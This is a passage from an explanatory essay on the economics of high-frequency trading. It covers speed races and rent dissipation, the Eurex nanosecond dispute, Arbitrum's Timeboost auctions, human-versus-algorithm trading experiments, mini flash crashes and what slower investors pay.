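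Menkveld and Zoican found that a faster system introduced on the same exchange two and a half years earlier had made trading more expensive. One reason the results differ may be that the firms that lost their microwave links in the rain had probably been using them largely to snipe, whereas most of the firms that bought extra speed in Stockholm in 2012 were trying to avoid being sniped.

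## What happens to the gains when rivals are equally fast?

The sniping model gave six firms their speed for nothing and let them share a prize of 3 a minute. If outsiders could buy the same speed, they would want a share too. So suppose that being fast costs each firm c a minute, including staff, computers, cables and an ordinary return on the money invested. N equally fast firms earn 3 ÷ N each, and others will join as long as that is more than c. Entry therefore stops when

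N × c = a × s/2.

The right-hand side is what investors pay through the spread, which equals the prize. Suppose c, each firm's cost of speed, is 0.5. Four firms would earn 0.75 each and keep 0.25 after paying for speed, so a fifth joins and then a sixth. With six firms, each earns 0.5, which only covers its cost. A seventh would reduce each firm's income to 0.43, less than the cost of speed, so it stays out.

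| Cost of speed per firm, per minute | Firms | Income per firm | Total spending on speed | Investors pay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 6 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |

Cheaper equipment brings in more firms but doesn't narrow the spread, because the spread doesn't depend on the number of firms. The firms use up all of the rent, which is income above what would keep them in the business, by competing for it. Economists call this rent dissipation. Budish gives the result as "Arms-race prize = expenditures on speed = cost to investors".

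Firms can use up most of a rent even if nobody new joins. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, fix the number of traders and let each one choose how much effort to put into being first. A trader's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort. In the simplest case, each unit of effort costs C. A trader who makes k units while its rivals make K between them then expects to earn

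V × k ÷ (k + K) − C × k,

where V is the prize. One more unit raises the chance of winning by about K ÷ (k + K)², so the trader stops adding effort when V × K ÷ (k + K)² = C. If all N traders reason this way, K is (N − 1) × k, and their total spending comes to

V × (N − 1) ÷ N.

With a prize of 3, three traders spend a total of 2, six spend 2.5, and twelve spend 2.75. The price of effort doesn't affect these totals. If it halves, each trader buys twice as much effort and spends the same amount.

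### Why firms keep paying

The firms would be better off if none of them bought speed, since they could then share the prize without spending any of it on upgrades. Suppose two equally slow firms share the prize of 3, and each can buy an upgrade for 1 a minute. A firm that upgrades alone wins every race. The table shows one firm's income after the cost of any upgrade.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival upgrades |
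|---|---:|---:|
| **Firm stays slow** | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Firm upgrades** | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Each firm earns more by upgrading, whatever its rival does, so both upgrade and get 0.5 each instead of 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When a supplier releases something even faster, the two firms face the same payoffs again.

Some firms do keep a profit, because speed costs them less than it costs their rivals. They may have better engineers, or equipment they can use in many markets at once. If speed costs five firms 0.3 a minute and everyone else 0.5, a sixth firm still joins but only breaks even, while the other five keep 0.2 each. Together, the six firms spend 2 of the prize of 3 on speed and keep 1. The concentration of race wins among six firms in London is consistent with differences like these.

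It is easy to confuse the prize, the fast firms' profit and the slow trader's loss. In the model, they behave quite differently:

| Amounts per minute | Prize | Fast firms' profit after costs | Slow market maker's loss to snipers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six firms, speed is free | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Six firms, each pays 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Five firms pay 0.3, one pays 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Competition between equally fast firms can remove the profit from speed, but one firm still wins each race, and a market maker who can't cancel her quotes in time still loses every race. Buying speed would leave her worse off. As the seventh fast firm, she would escape one snipe in seven, which would save her about 0.43 a minute, but the speed would cost her 0.5 a minute.

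The second step of the argument relies on fast firms' profits, but profits are an unreliable sign of whether speed matters. In the middle row of the table, the fast firms only cover their costs, yet any that stopped paying for speed would stop winning races, and a newcomer could take its place.

### Fourteen times faster, for the same money

The trade between ES and SPY tests the model. Budish and colleagues measured how long the gaps between the two prices lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the median profit from each opportunity stayed near 0.08 index points, or about $4 on a futures contract. Firms therefore earned about the same amount for acting about 14 times as fast, whereas in most trades competition would have reduced the profit. Budish describes the opportunities as looking like a "constant".

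This makes sense if news determines the size of the gap. When the futures price jumps in Chicago, faster traders close the gap sooner, but the fund's old price is wrong by the same amount whether the fastest trader needs 97 milliseconds or 7. The number of opportunities rose and fell with volatility, as the model also predicts.

Even the 97 milliseconds available in 2005 were too short for a person to react. By 2011, a good computer alone wasn't enough, because news from Chicago took about 8 milliseconds to arrive by the older cable route, and the gap would often have closed by then.

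The test covers only one pair of securities and ends in 2011. It also measures only the available profit, so it can't show whether the winners had any left after paying for their equipment. But traders in London were still racing for stale quotes in 2015, so the opportunity for profit seems to have lasted through several more rounds of upgrades.

### From a cable to four bytes

Spread Networks spent $300 million on the straighter cable of 2010, which cut the round trip between New York and Chicago by 3 milliseconds. At about $75 million a year, the ES–SPY trade alone would have taken four years to cover that cost, though the cable served other trades too.

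The cable soon lost most of its value for high-speed trading because microwave towers could carry the same prices faster. Light travels about a third more slowly through glass than through air, so the towers could get close to the physical minimum of 4 milliseconds each way. Any trading firm that wanted to keep competing on speed had to pay for the towers as well.

Once signals were travelling almost as fast as possible along an almost straight line, firms had little more to gain from improving the route, so they worked on speeding up the computers at each end. Many now use FPGAs, chips whose circuits a firm can reconfigure for a single task. Global Trading's *The need for speed* describes how a firm using these chips can start sending its order before it has received the whole message it is responding to.

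A dispute at Eurex, a large German derivatives exchange, shows how small the margins have become. Eurex's *Insights into trading system dynamics* explains that traders' messages pass through switches that start forwarding a message as soon as its first bytes arrive, and that those bytes reserve a place on the line to the next switch. A trader can therefore gain by starting to send a message before knowing whether there is any reason to trade, and traders were sending messages purely to hold a place. In July 2020 Eurex gave traders an address for these false starts, so that the first switch would discard them.

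Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, claims that some rivals got round Eurex's controls by starting messages early and then deliberately corrupting the ones they didn't need. Mondo Visione's *Mosaic Finance vs. Eurex* (2025) reports Mosaic's allegations that this method let firms send millions of orders a second, against a limit of 30,000, and had been in use for three years. The method saved about 3.2 nanoseconds, according to Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. That is just over a millionth of the time the 2010 cable saved. Eurex's lines, which carry 10 billion bits a second, can send 32 bits in 3.2 nanoseconds.

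The allegation of wrongdoing remains unproven. Eurex denies it and says that its switches discarded the messages before they reached the trading system. Mosaic's estimates of the money involved vary. Slashdot reports the firm's claim that rivals made hundreds of millions of dollars, while Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports a claim of €75 million in losses to market participants. A court in Wiesbaden rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without ruling on the substance. Eurex then announced a technical change for 20 April 2026, and Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* quotes people who regard it as effectively a ban on the practice.

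Whoever is right, both sides treat a few nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel one metre, as worth fighting over. Mosaic says the practice brought it close to insolvency. If that is true, one of the world's fastest firms nearly failed because others were faster by that small margin.

### Who gets the money

Budish estimates the size of the arms race at roughly "on order of $10bn's per year". That must include much more than shares, since races in the world's share markets are worth about $5 billion a year. If the firms spend most of this money on speed, it becomes income for whoever supplies that speed.

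Exchanges receive part of the gains. An investor can buy the same share on many exchanges, so an exchange that charged high trading fees would lose business. But only Nasdaq can sell a place beside Nasdaq's own computers, or the fastest feed of Nasdaq's own prices. In a model that Budish developed with Robin Lee and John Shim, competition therefore keeps trading fees low while exchanges profit from selling speed. The three economists estimated that the large American exchange groups took in roughly $1 billion from data feeds, colocation and connections in 2018. At the London rate, races on those exchanges would have been worth about $2.8 billion that year (58% of $4.8 billion). So the exchanges may have collected as much as a third of the value of the races, although some of the banks and brokers that bought fast data weren't racing.

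Only part of this "dissipation" is waste. If an exchange charges far more for a cable than the cable costs, the difference goes from the trading firms to the exchange's owners. The waste is in building towers that duplicate other towers and employing engineers who could have been doing something else. Capponi and Zhu similarly distinguish between spending on speed that goes to the trading platform and spending that goes to outside suppliers.

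Some of the gains also go to employees, and Budish suggests that skilled people may be the most important thing the firms pay for. According to its accounts, Virtu spent more on pay than on communications and data processing in 2013 and still made a large profit, so its rivals hadn't competed all of that profit away. Pay can also hide a rent. If a few programmers are much better than the rest, firms will bid up their salaries, and a firm may then report little profit even as its staff become rich.

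The consultancy Tabb Group estimated that high-frequency traders' total revenue from American shares fell from about $7.2 billion in 2009 to less than $1 billion in 2017. Equally fast rivals can't explain this by themselves, because in the model their arrival raises the firms' costs but doesn't change total revenue. But 2009 came just after a financial crisis, and high-frequency traders earn less in calmer markets. Revenue would also have fallen if market makers competed harder on price, or if slower traders learned to avoid the fast ones.

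Tabb's figure for 2017 is much smaller than the 2018 prize of $2.8 billion, possibly because fast firms took much of that prize from each other, as they did in London. If American races resembled London's, the firms' net gain from everyone else was 37% of the prize, or about $1.0 billion. That is close to Tabb's figure, but partly by luck, since the figure should also include what the firms earn from the spread.

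Recent revenues are much larger. Jane Street, a New York trading firm, took in about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, and about $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone. Its 2024 revenue was about four times the estimated total value of all races in the world's share markets. Including futures and options would raise that estimate, perhaps several times over, but Jane Street would still have had to win an implausible share of all races to earn most of its money from racing. It also trades bonds and holds some positions for far longer than a high-frequency trader would.

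Virtu's trading income of $2.1 billion in 2025 is hard to credit to speed for a different reason. In 2017 Virtu bought the company that had absorbed Knight Capital, and with it a business that fills ordinary investors' orders. Brokers send those orders directly to Virtu, so it doesn't have to win a race on an exchange to get each trade. Speed still helps such a firm price and hedge what it buys, but outsiders can't tell how much income Virtu would lose if it were slower.

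### An auction for 200 milliseconds

The cryptocurrency network Arbitrum offers a better measurement, because it has openly sold a speed advantage since 2025. Arbitrum processes transactions cheaply, then records them in batches on Ethereum, a larger and slower network. Most of the racing on Arbitrum resembles the race between ES and SPY. Prices on big conventional exchanges such as Binance change constantly, while Arbitrum's automated exchanges mostly adjust theirs when somebody trades, so their quotes go stale.

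A computer called the sequencer puts Arbitrum's transactions in order. Until April 2025, it took them as they arrived. Because public networks add random delays, traders gained little from better cables, so they sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. Each failed copy cost a fee. Capponi and Zhu treat the copies as units of effort in their contest. If an opportunity is worth $3, a failed copy costs 10 cents and six traders take part, their formula gives 25 copies in total, of which 24 fail.

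Arbitrum introduced its auctions, known as Timeboost, on 17 April 2025. Every minute, traders submit secret bids for the next minute's "express lane", and bidding closes 15 seconds before that minute begins. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The sequencer handles the winner's transactions at once and holds back everyone else's for 200 milliseconds. Arbitrum sells a relative speed advantage, which it creates by slowing other traders down, since the winner's own messages travel no faster than before.

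In theory, equal rivals should bid up the price of the lane until winning it brings no extra profit. Suppose two traders could each make $20 in the next minute with the lane and $5 without it. The lane is worth $15 to each, so both bid $15. The winner makes $20, pays $15 and keeps $5, the same as the loser. The $15 goes to the Arbitrum DAO, the organization of token holders that governs the network.

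In practice, the DAO got a good deal less than this. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed the auctions until April 2026. Over the first year, the DAO collected 2,442.84 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $7.1 million. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74% of the auctions. The study compares what each paid with the estimated arbitrage profits made through its lane:

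| | Paid for the lane, in ETH | Arbitrage profit, in ETH | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wintermute | 1,079 | 2,267 | 48% |
| Selini Capital | 1,009 | 2,648 | 38% |
| Kairos (profit of its customers) | 301 | 666 | 45% |

Together, the payments came to about 43% of the profits. The traders probably bid away a larger share of the advantage than that, because they would have made some of the same trades without the lane and had no reason to pay for those. But the study also gives a dollar total for these profits that is about twice as large, apparently because that total excludes losing trades, and the payments are only about 22% of it.

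The two firms were also not quite equal in any given minute. In half of the auctions, the winning bid was at least 1.61 times the price paid, so the winner often valued the lane much more than the runner-up did. One firm might have held a currency it wanted to sell, or had lower trading costs on Binance.

Bidders also had to guess what the next minute would bring. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between bids and the value that winners then extracted. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi, 2026) measured the relationship over longer periods as well, using rank correlation, which is 1 when higher bids always go with higher profits. For Wintermute, it was 0.45 over a single minute. For all winners together, it rose from 0.68 when trading was added up over five minutes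 to 0.80 over an hour.

The bidders could tell a busy hour from a quiet one, but they couldn't tell which minute would contain the big price jump. They were still willing to pay for speed because the winner of the lane could react to a jump without having predicted it. This directly supports the third step of the argument, since both firms bid for a 200-millisecond lead while facing the same uncertainty about the next minute.

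Researchers disagree about whether the auctions reduced waste. Capponi and Zhu found that duplicate transactions fell and Arbitrum's revenue rose, compared with similar networks without such auctions. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that about 30% of express-lane transactions still failed, and concluded that some of the useless traffic had moved into the lane. Both findings can be true. The comparison with other networks better shows what the auctions changed, since traffic might have risen or fallen anyway, but the 30% failure rate means that paying for priority didn't end speculative attempts.

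The competition largely stopped on 12 February 2026, when Wintermute and Selini gave up bidding seriously against each other and began to buy access through Kairos. Kairos bids for the whole minute and lets its customers use the lane for individual transactions. Over the next six days it won 99.6% of the auctions, usually bidding 0.004 ETH and typically paying only slightly more than the 0.001 ETH minimum.

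An unidentified bidder briefly disrupted this arrangement. For several hours on 17 and 18 February, it bid just under Kairos's usual amount in every round, then switched to a lower fixed bid. It won only about 1% of the rounds it entered but set the price in 96% of them, so one more serious rival was enough to make Kairos pay several times the minimum.

Later on 18 February, Arbitrum raised the minimum price to 0.0075 ETH, and fewer than 2% of the following week's rounds received a bid. Arbitrum restored the old minimum on 25 February. All three firms then returned to the auction, but Wintermute and Selini mostly bid close to the minimum, and Kairos won 78% of the rounds.

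According to Mamageishvili and colleagues, the price paid fell from 62.7% of the winning bid in early February to 14.8% after the minimum came back down. Part of that fall reflects higher bids by Kairos, whose median bid rose from 0.0069 to 0.0182 ETH. But the median bids of Wintermute and Selini, which often set the price, fell by about two thirds. Estimated profits from arbitrage stayed broadly the same, so being first was worth about as much as before, but Arbitrum received less of that value.

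The researchers saw no evidence of an explicit agreement, and the firms may simply have preferred to pay for each transaction rather than risk paying for a whole minute. Still, the effect was much like escaping a prisoner's dilemma. Free entry uses up a rent only while rivals keep competing for it, and here two firms accounted for nearly all the demand. Wintermute and Selini pay Kairos privately, so public records don't show how the three divide the money that used to go to Arbitrum.

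## What became of slower traders?

Competition among fast firms can eliminate their profits from speed, but it doesn't compensate slower traders. How much slower traders have lost depends on whether they did the same job as the fast firms. Human market makers did, and computers have taken over almost all of their work. Long-term investors trade rarely and for different reasons than the fast firms, so they lose very little to faster traders.

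### The specialists and the pits

For most of the twentieth century, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had a specialist, a market maker who stood at a fixed post on the trading floor, ran the auction in that stock and traded with his firm's money. Specialists and the brokers around them had a speed advantage because they saw orders before anyone outside the building. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* weighs the disadvantage to everyone who traded from elsewhere against the benefit that people who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to cooperate.

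The exchange automated the specialist's job in stages. Specialists published the best bid and ask by hand until early 2003, when the exchange began to phase in software that updated the quote after every change in the order book. At the end of 2006 it introduced its Hybrid Market, in which computers executed far more orders without help from the floor. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) reports that the time needed to fill a market order fell from 10 seconds to less than one. Specialists no longer had time to read an order and decide whether to trade with it. Floor trading shrank, and in 2008 the exchange replaced the specialists with "designated market makers", who rely mainly on algorithms.

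Chicago's futures traders, who bargained in pits by shouting and making hand signals, lasted longer. CME Group, which owns the city's main futures exchanges, closed most of its futures pits in July 2015. By then they handled only about 1% of its futures trading.

Computers probably replaced many human market makers for reasons that had little to do with microseconds. A person making one trade every 10 seconds throughout New York's 6.5-hour trading day would make 2,340 trades. It would take almost 1,400 such people to match the 3.2 million trades a day that Virtu reported in early 2014, and Virtu's entire pay bill for 2013 would have given each of them about $57,000. Computers could have replaced most human market makers on cost alone, even if they had reacted no faster than people.

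Some people kept a role. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) examines how the New York exchange replaced its floor intermediaries with algorithms while preserving the market's social structure. Beunza and Millo argue that this design made the exchange more resilient in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 7% in five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next twenty.

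In January 2015, Switzerland's central bank removed its cap on the Swiss franc without warning. *High Frequency Trading* (2019), an annotated bibliography, quotes a study which found that algorithms withdrew from the market and added to the franc's volatility, while human traders did the opposite. Human judgement was apparently still useful on days that the programs' designers hadn't planned for. But such days are rare and can't support nearly as many jobs as everyday market making once did.

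### People and computers in the currency market

Trading records rarely show whether a person or a computer made a trade, but the records used in *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) do. They cover most of the world's trading between dealers in three currency pairs (euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen) from September 2003 to December 2007. They let Chaboud and colleagues sort the trades into four types, according to whether a person or a computer posted the quote and whether a person or a computer accepted it.

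People still seemed to know more than computers about where exchange rates were going. In a 2012 draft, Chaboud and colleagues reported that trades initiated by people explained more of the variation in exchange rates than those initiated by computers, and they described people as still the "informed" traders.

Computers were better than people at triangular arbitrage, which exploits inconsistencies among three exchange rates. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs ¥110, a euro should cost ¥154. If it costs ¥154.10 instead, a trader can turn $1,400,000 into €1,000,000, sell the euros for ¥154,100,000 and change the yen back into about $1,400,909. She makes $909 before costs, without having to predict exchange rates. A person can find this trade with a calculator, but a computer will complete it before the person has typed in the first number.

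These opportunities became rarer as algorithmic trading grew, and Chaboud and colleagues link the change mainly to computers that accepted other traders' quotes. So computers took over the arithmetic, while people still had an advantage in judging what currencies were worth. The data end in 2007, so they can't show how long that advantage lasted.

### Why software beat people in the laboratory

The computers that replaced human traders were cheaper as well as faster, and they made fewer mistakes. Researchers can separate the effects of these advantages more easily in experiments than in market records.

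*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes the first experiment to put people and trading software in the same market. In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can post or accept offers at any time, as on an exchange. Each trader in experiments of this kind gets private instructions. A buyer might learn that the experimenter will pay her 350 for a unit, so she keeps the difference between 350 and the price she pays. If supply and demand balance at a price of 200, she should expect to make 150. If she buys at 190, she makes 160, and her efficiency is 160 ÷ 150, or 107%.

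The IBM team used two programs. One started with a target profit margin and raised or lowered it in response to other traders' offers and trades. The other used recent trading to estimate how likely another trader was to accept each price, then chose the price with the highest expected gain. Suppose the second program was selling a unit that cost 100 and estimated an 80% chance of selling at 180 and a 50% chance at 220. The expected gains would be 0.8 × 80 = 64 and 0.5 × 120 = 60, so it would ask for 180.

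*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) describes six sessions, each with equal numbers of people and software agents. The agents outperformed the people in all six. They earned an average of 10,381 to the people's 7,358, or 41% more, and their average efficiency was 102.6%, compared with 87.6% for people. An efficiency above 100% means the agents got better prices than they would have in a perfectly balanced market, at the expense of whoever traded with them.

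Five sessions used fast agents, which paused for about a second between actions but resumed early whenever anyone posted a quote or traded. The sixth used slow agents, which paused for about five seconds and resumed early only for trades. The slow agents also beat the people, so the software didn't need to react to every quote to win. But this was only one session, and results in these experiments vary a lot between sessions.

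Speed and accuracy also worked together. Das and colleagues found that fast agents gained partly by accepting badly priced offers before anyone else could. This is much like sniping, except that the prices were wrong because of people's mistakes rather than news.

Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) tested speed more directly in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*. They gave every agent the same program and varied only how long it paused between actions. In March 2012 they ran 24 ten-minute markets, each with six students and six agents, and discarded one because of a system failure. The last column of the table gives the difference between the agents' profits and the students' as a percentage of the average of the two.

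| Agents' sleep time | Markets | Agents' efficiency | People's efficiency | Agents' profit advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 99.2% | 97.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 second | 5 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 1.4% |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 99.0% | 97.2% | 1.8% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 98.5% | 98.1% | 0.4% |

The agents earned more overall, but the differences between the speeds were small enough to be due to chance. On the same measure, the gap in the IBM experiment was about 34%. The two experiments differed in too many ways to say why their results differed. The students in 2012 had studied trading software or belonged to an investment society, and each played six times.

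Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Only four groups of students took part, so the results from the 23 markets are not fully independent. Sleeping agents also woke early whenever they received a new instruction or news of a trade. An agent with a sleep time of 10 seconds could therefore respond at once to some of the most important events, which would hide part of the effect of speed.

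Speed changed who traded with whom. With equal numbers of people and agents, about half of all trades should have been between two people or two agents. The share was close to that when agents waited 1 or 10 seconds between actions, but significantly higher when they waited 0.1 seconds. Cartlidge and Cliff take this as tentative evidence that a market splits when software acts faster than people can, and that the agents then trade mostly with each other.

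An earlier series, from 2011, seemed to show that fast agents did much more harm. People's efficiency was 96.3% against agents that slept for 10 seconds but only 90.6% against agents that slept for 0.1 seconds. The researchers later found a bug that made agents accept an offer whenever the bid and the ask were within 15% of each other, which often meant trading at a poor price. Fast agents made many of these bad trades with each other, so the losses of some were gains for others, while people had to trade in a market whose prices had drifted from the right level. The effect disappeared in the 2012 series, which cut the threshold to 1%.

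Other experiments suggest that how agents handle orders can matter more than how fast they react. *Why Robots Failed* (De Luca, 2015) found that people sometimes beat agents that worked on one order at a time, but never beat agents that could manage several at once. *The Strategic Impact of Pace in Double Auction Bargaining* (Gjerstad, 2007) varied how often automated buyers and sellers made offers. The patient ones did best, while the impatient ones did about as well as people. A seller who lowers her price every second may give up money she could have had by waiting.

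In these experiments, accuracy explains most of the gap and speed explains little of it. But speed is valuable on a real exchange because public news changes what everyone's units are worth, and the experiments include no such news. Each trader's instructions are also private, so a reasonable offer stays reasonable for a while and there are few stale quotes to exploit.

Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, revealed public information about an asset's value during trading, which algorithms could react to faster than people. When algorithms that posted quotes replaced some of the human traders, the market's total gains rose, but the algorithms captured the increase and people were no better off. Algorithms that accepted other traders' quotes left total gains unchanged. If these algorithms earned more than the people they replaced, the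 extra money must have come from the other traders, as it does in the sniping model.

### Price spikes too brief for people

Some researchers think computers have already pushed people out of real markets at the shortest timescales. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if, in less than 1.5 seconds, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. Cartlidge and Cliff report that the search found 18,520 such events, about 15 per trading day.

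Many of these prices recovered almost immediately. For news to have caused these swings, equally important good news would have had to follow bad news within about a second, thousands of times. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the events came from "crowds" of algorithms interacting too fast for people to take part. They also found that spikes were more common when the wider market was unstable.

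Many of the spikes have a simpler explanation. Suppose a share trades at $20 and buyers have placed bids at one-cent intervals from that price down. A sell order large enough to fill the bids at 18 successive prices, from $20.00 to $19.83, lowers the price 17 times in a row, by a total of 0.85%. The exchange can process this in well under a second. Other traders then post new bids, and the price recovers. This meets the definition of a crash even though only one trader, possibly a person, did anything unusual.

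In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) found evidence for this explanation in the four most volatile months of the same period. They blamed many of the crashes on intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take quotes at many prices on several exchanges at once. American rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so these orders can also trade at the worse prices behind it.

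The number of spikes is therefore poor evidence of how often algorithms compete with each other, though it shows that prices can now fall and recover before a person notices. A slower trader can lose money from a spike only if she trades during it. If her order to sell £10,000 of shares arrives at the bottom of a 0.8% fall, for example, she gets £80 less. She can avoid this by setting a minimum price.

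### What long-term investors pay

The race for speed costs an ordinary investor very little. The rate estimated from London's message data is roughly half a basis point, or £5 on a £100,000 purchase of shares. Britain's 0.5% tax on most purchases of British shares would be £500 on the same amount.

If she keeps the shares for ten years and they grow by 5% a year, she gains about £63,000. When she sells, she pays about £8 more towards the race, bringing her total to about £13. Her result depends on how the companies do and what other investors will pay for the shares in ten years, not on learning today's price a few microseconds sooner.

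A pension fund trades more often. If it replaces half its holdings every year, it sells £50,000 of shares and buys £50,000 of others for every £100,000 it manages. That adds £5 a year in costs, compared with £500 for a management fee of 0.5%.

Large funds may lose more than half a basis point, because that figure covers only races for stale quotes. A fund that wants a million shares usually splits its order into small pieces and buys over several hours or days. A fast trader may detect the early pieces and buy ahead of the later ones. If such trading raised the fund's average price by one basis point, a £100 million purchase would cost £10,000 more, twice the £5,000 that the races would cost it.

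Investors have also gained from automation. *What Do We Know About High Frequency Trading* explains that computers can make markets at lower cost than people, and that competition can pass the savings on to investors through narrower spreads and smaller commissions. Overall trading costs fell as computers replaced people, and defenders of high-frequency trading often cite this as a reason to leave it alone.

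Critics such as Budish reply that the savings came from automation, not the race for speed. One way to test this is to compare changes that replaced people against those that made trading faster.

In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange introduced automated quoting software for a few stocks at a time, which let researchers separate its effects from other changes in the market. Hendershott and colleagues, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity*, found that spreads narrowed and adverse selection declined, especially for large companies. One likely reason is that algorithms could see an accurate quote immediately instead of waiting for a specialist to enter it.

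The New York Stock Exchange's Hybrid Market made trading more expensive. Hendershott and Moulton found that spreads widened because market makers lost more to adverse selection. Traders also cooperated less as floor trading declined, according to the 2007 paper *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*. The effect on prices is less clear. The same paper found that temporary price swings increased, whereas Hendershott and Moulton concluded in 2011 that prices had become more efficient.

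Changes that only made computers faster have had mixed effects. One upgrade to the Nordic exchanges widened spreads, and a later one in Stockholm narrowed them. Trading in New York became cheaper when rain cut the microwave links. By contrast, *Low-Latency Trading* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2013) found that Nasdaq shares had narrower spreads, more shares on offer and less short-term volatility when low-latency traders were more active. But its activity measure includes market making by fast firms, so the result doesn't show that investors benefit when those firms save another microsecond.

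The critics are probably right that most of the savings came from automation rather than the race for speed, since replacing a specialist who types in quotes is a much bigger change than replacing a fast computer with a slightly faster one. It is harder to know whether firms would have automated as quickly without the prospect of profits from speed. If they wouldn't have, the race contributed to the cheaper trading of the 2000s, though that wouldn't justify what firms spend on it now.

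### Why the fastest firms don't own the market

If a firm that wins almost every day started with $100 million and doubled its money each year, it would have about $105 trillion after 20 years. That would be enough to buy more than 80% of the world's listed shares, which SIFMA, a trade association for American securities firms, valued at about $127 trillion at the end of 2024.

But if the same firm earned $100 million every year no matter how much money it had, it would have only $2.1 billion after 20 years. Latency arbitrage is much closer to this case, because more capital doesn't create more stale quotes.

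Carol's snipe shows why. She bought Alice's 500 shares at $112.42 and sold them at $112.66. Suppose other sellers had also been offering 500 shares at every price from $112.43 to $112.65, and that Carol could win all of them and sell everything at $112.66. Ignoring fees and the cost of her hedge, she would do as follows:

| Money available | Shares worth buying | Total gain | Gain per $1,000 available |
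|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $56,210 | 500 | $120 | $2.13 |
| $674,850 | 6,000 | $1,110 | $1.64 |
| $1,350,420 | 12,000 | $1,500 | $1.11 |
| $13,504,200 | 12,000 | $1,500 | $0.11 |

Carol earns 24 cents each on the first 500 shares and only one cent each on the last 500. After that, sellers want at least as much as she can get by reselling, so she has no use for the rest of her money. Because it takes very little capital to capture all the available profit, a fast firm can earn an enormous return on a small sum yet be unable to grow by reinvesting it.

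The total prize grows when people trade more or when prices jump further, and a fast firm controls neither. It can try to win a larger share of the races, but the possible gain is limited. The most successful firm in London won 21% of the races in FTSE 100 shares, so if all races were worth the same, winning every one would have increased its winnings less than fivefold. A fast firm can also expand into new markets, as Virtu did, but it will find other fast firms there. The prize also depends on the exchanges' rules, which slower participants can sometimes change.

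The money to be won in trading races is also tiny compared with the value of the shares. At $5 billion a year, races in the world's share markets are worth about 0.4 basis points of the $127 trillion that the shares were worth in 2024. A firm that won every race, spent nothing on equipment and saved all the money would need about 25,000 years to buy the world's shares at that value. Even Jane Street's entire trading revenue for 2024 was about 1.6 basis points of the total.

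If the world's shares return 5% a year, their owners earn about $6.4 trillion, more than 1,200 times what high-speed traders earn from being faster. At that return, someone who owned a thousandth of the market and never traded would make more than all of those traders combined make from their speed.

A fast firm that buys shares with its profits and holds them for years becomes a long-term investor like any other. Its microwave towers and specialised chips won't help it work out which companies will do well.

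Fast firms can be important without owning much. If those that act as market makers all withdrew their quotes at once, investors would find it harder to trade.

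## Can slower participants change the rules?

A sniper's profit depends on the rule that exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Exchanges can replace that rule, though regulators can forbid the replacement. On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, a Chicago exchange's computer suspended the rule for five seconds.

### Five seconds in Chicago

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US securities and futures regulators (the SEC and CFTC), reconstructs the crash. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor's program began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a fixed share of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought a net total of about 3,300 contracts, then started selling them. Soon they were mostly trading with each other, which raised trading volume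 and so made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected that the next trades would push the price too far and stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still send and cancel orders. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. After trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

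The fast firms would not have absorbed 75,000 contracts, because they avoid holding large positions, so slower traders had to buy them. The five-second pause was about 20 times as long as a person takes to react, which gave slower traders time to consider the price before it changed. But this was a single event, and bargain hunters might have started buying then even without the pause, because the future had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes.

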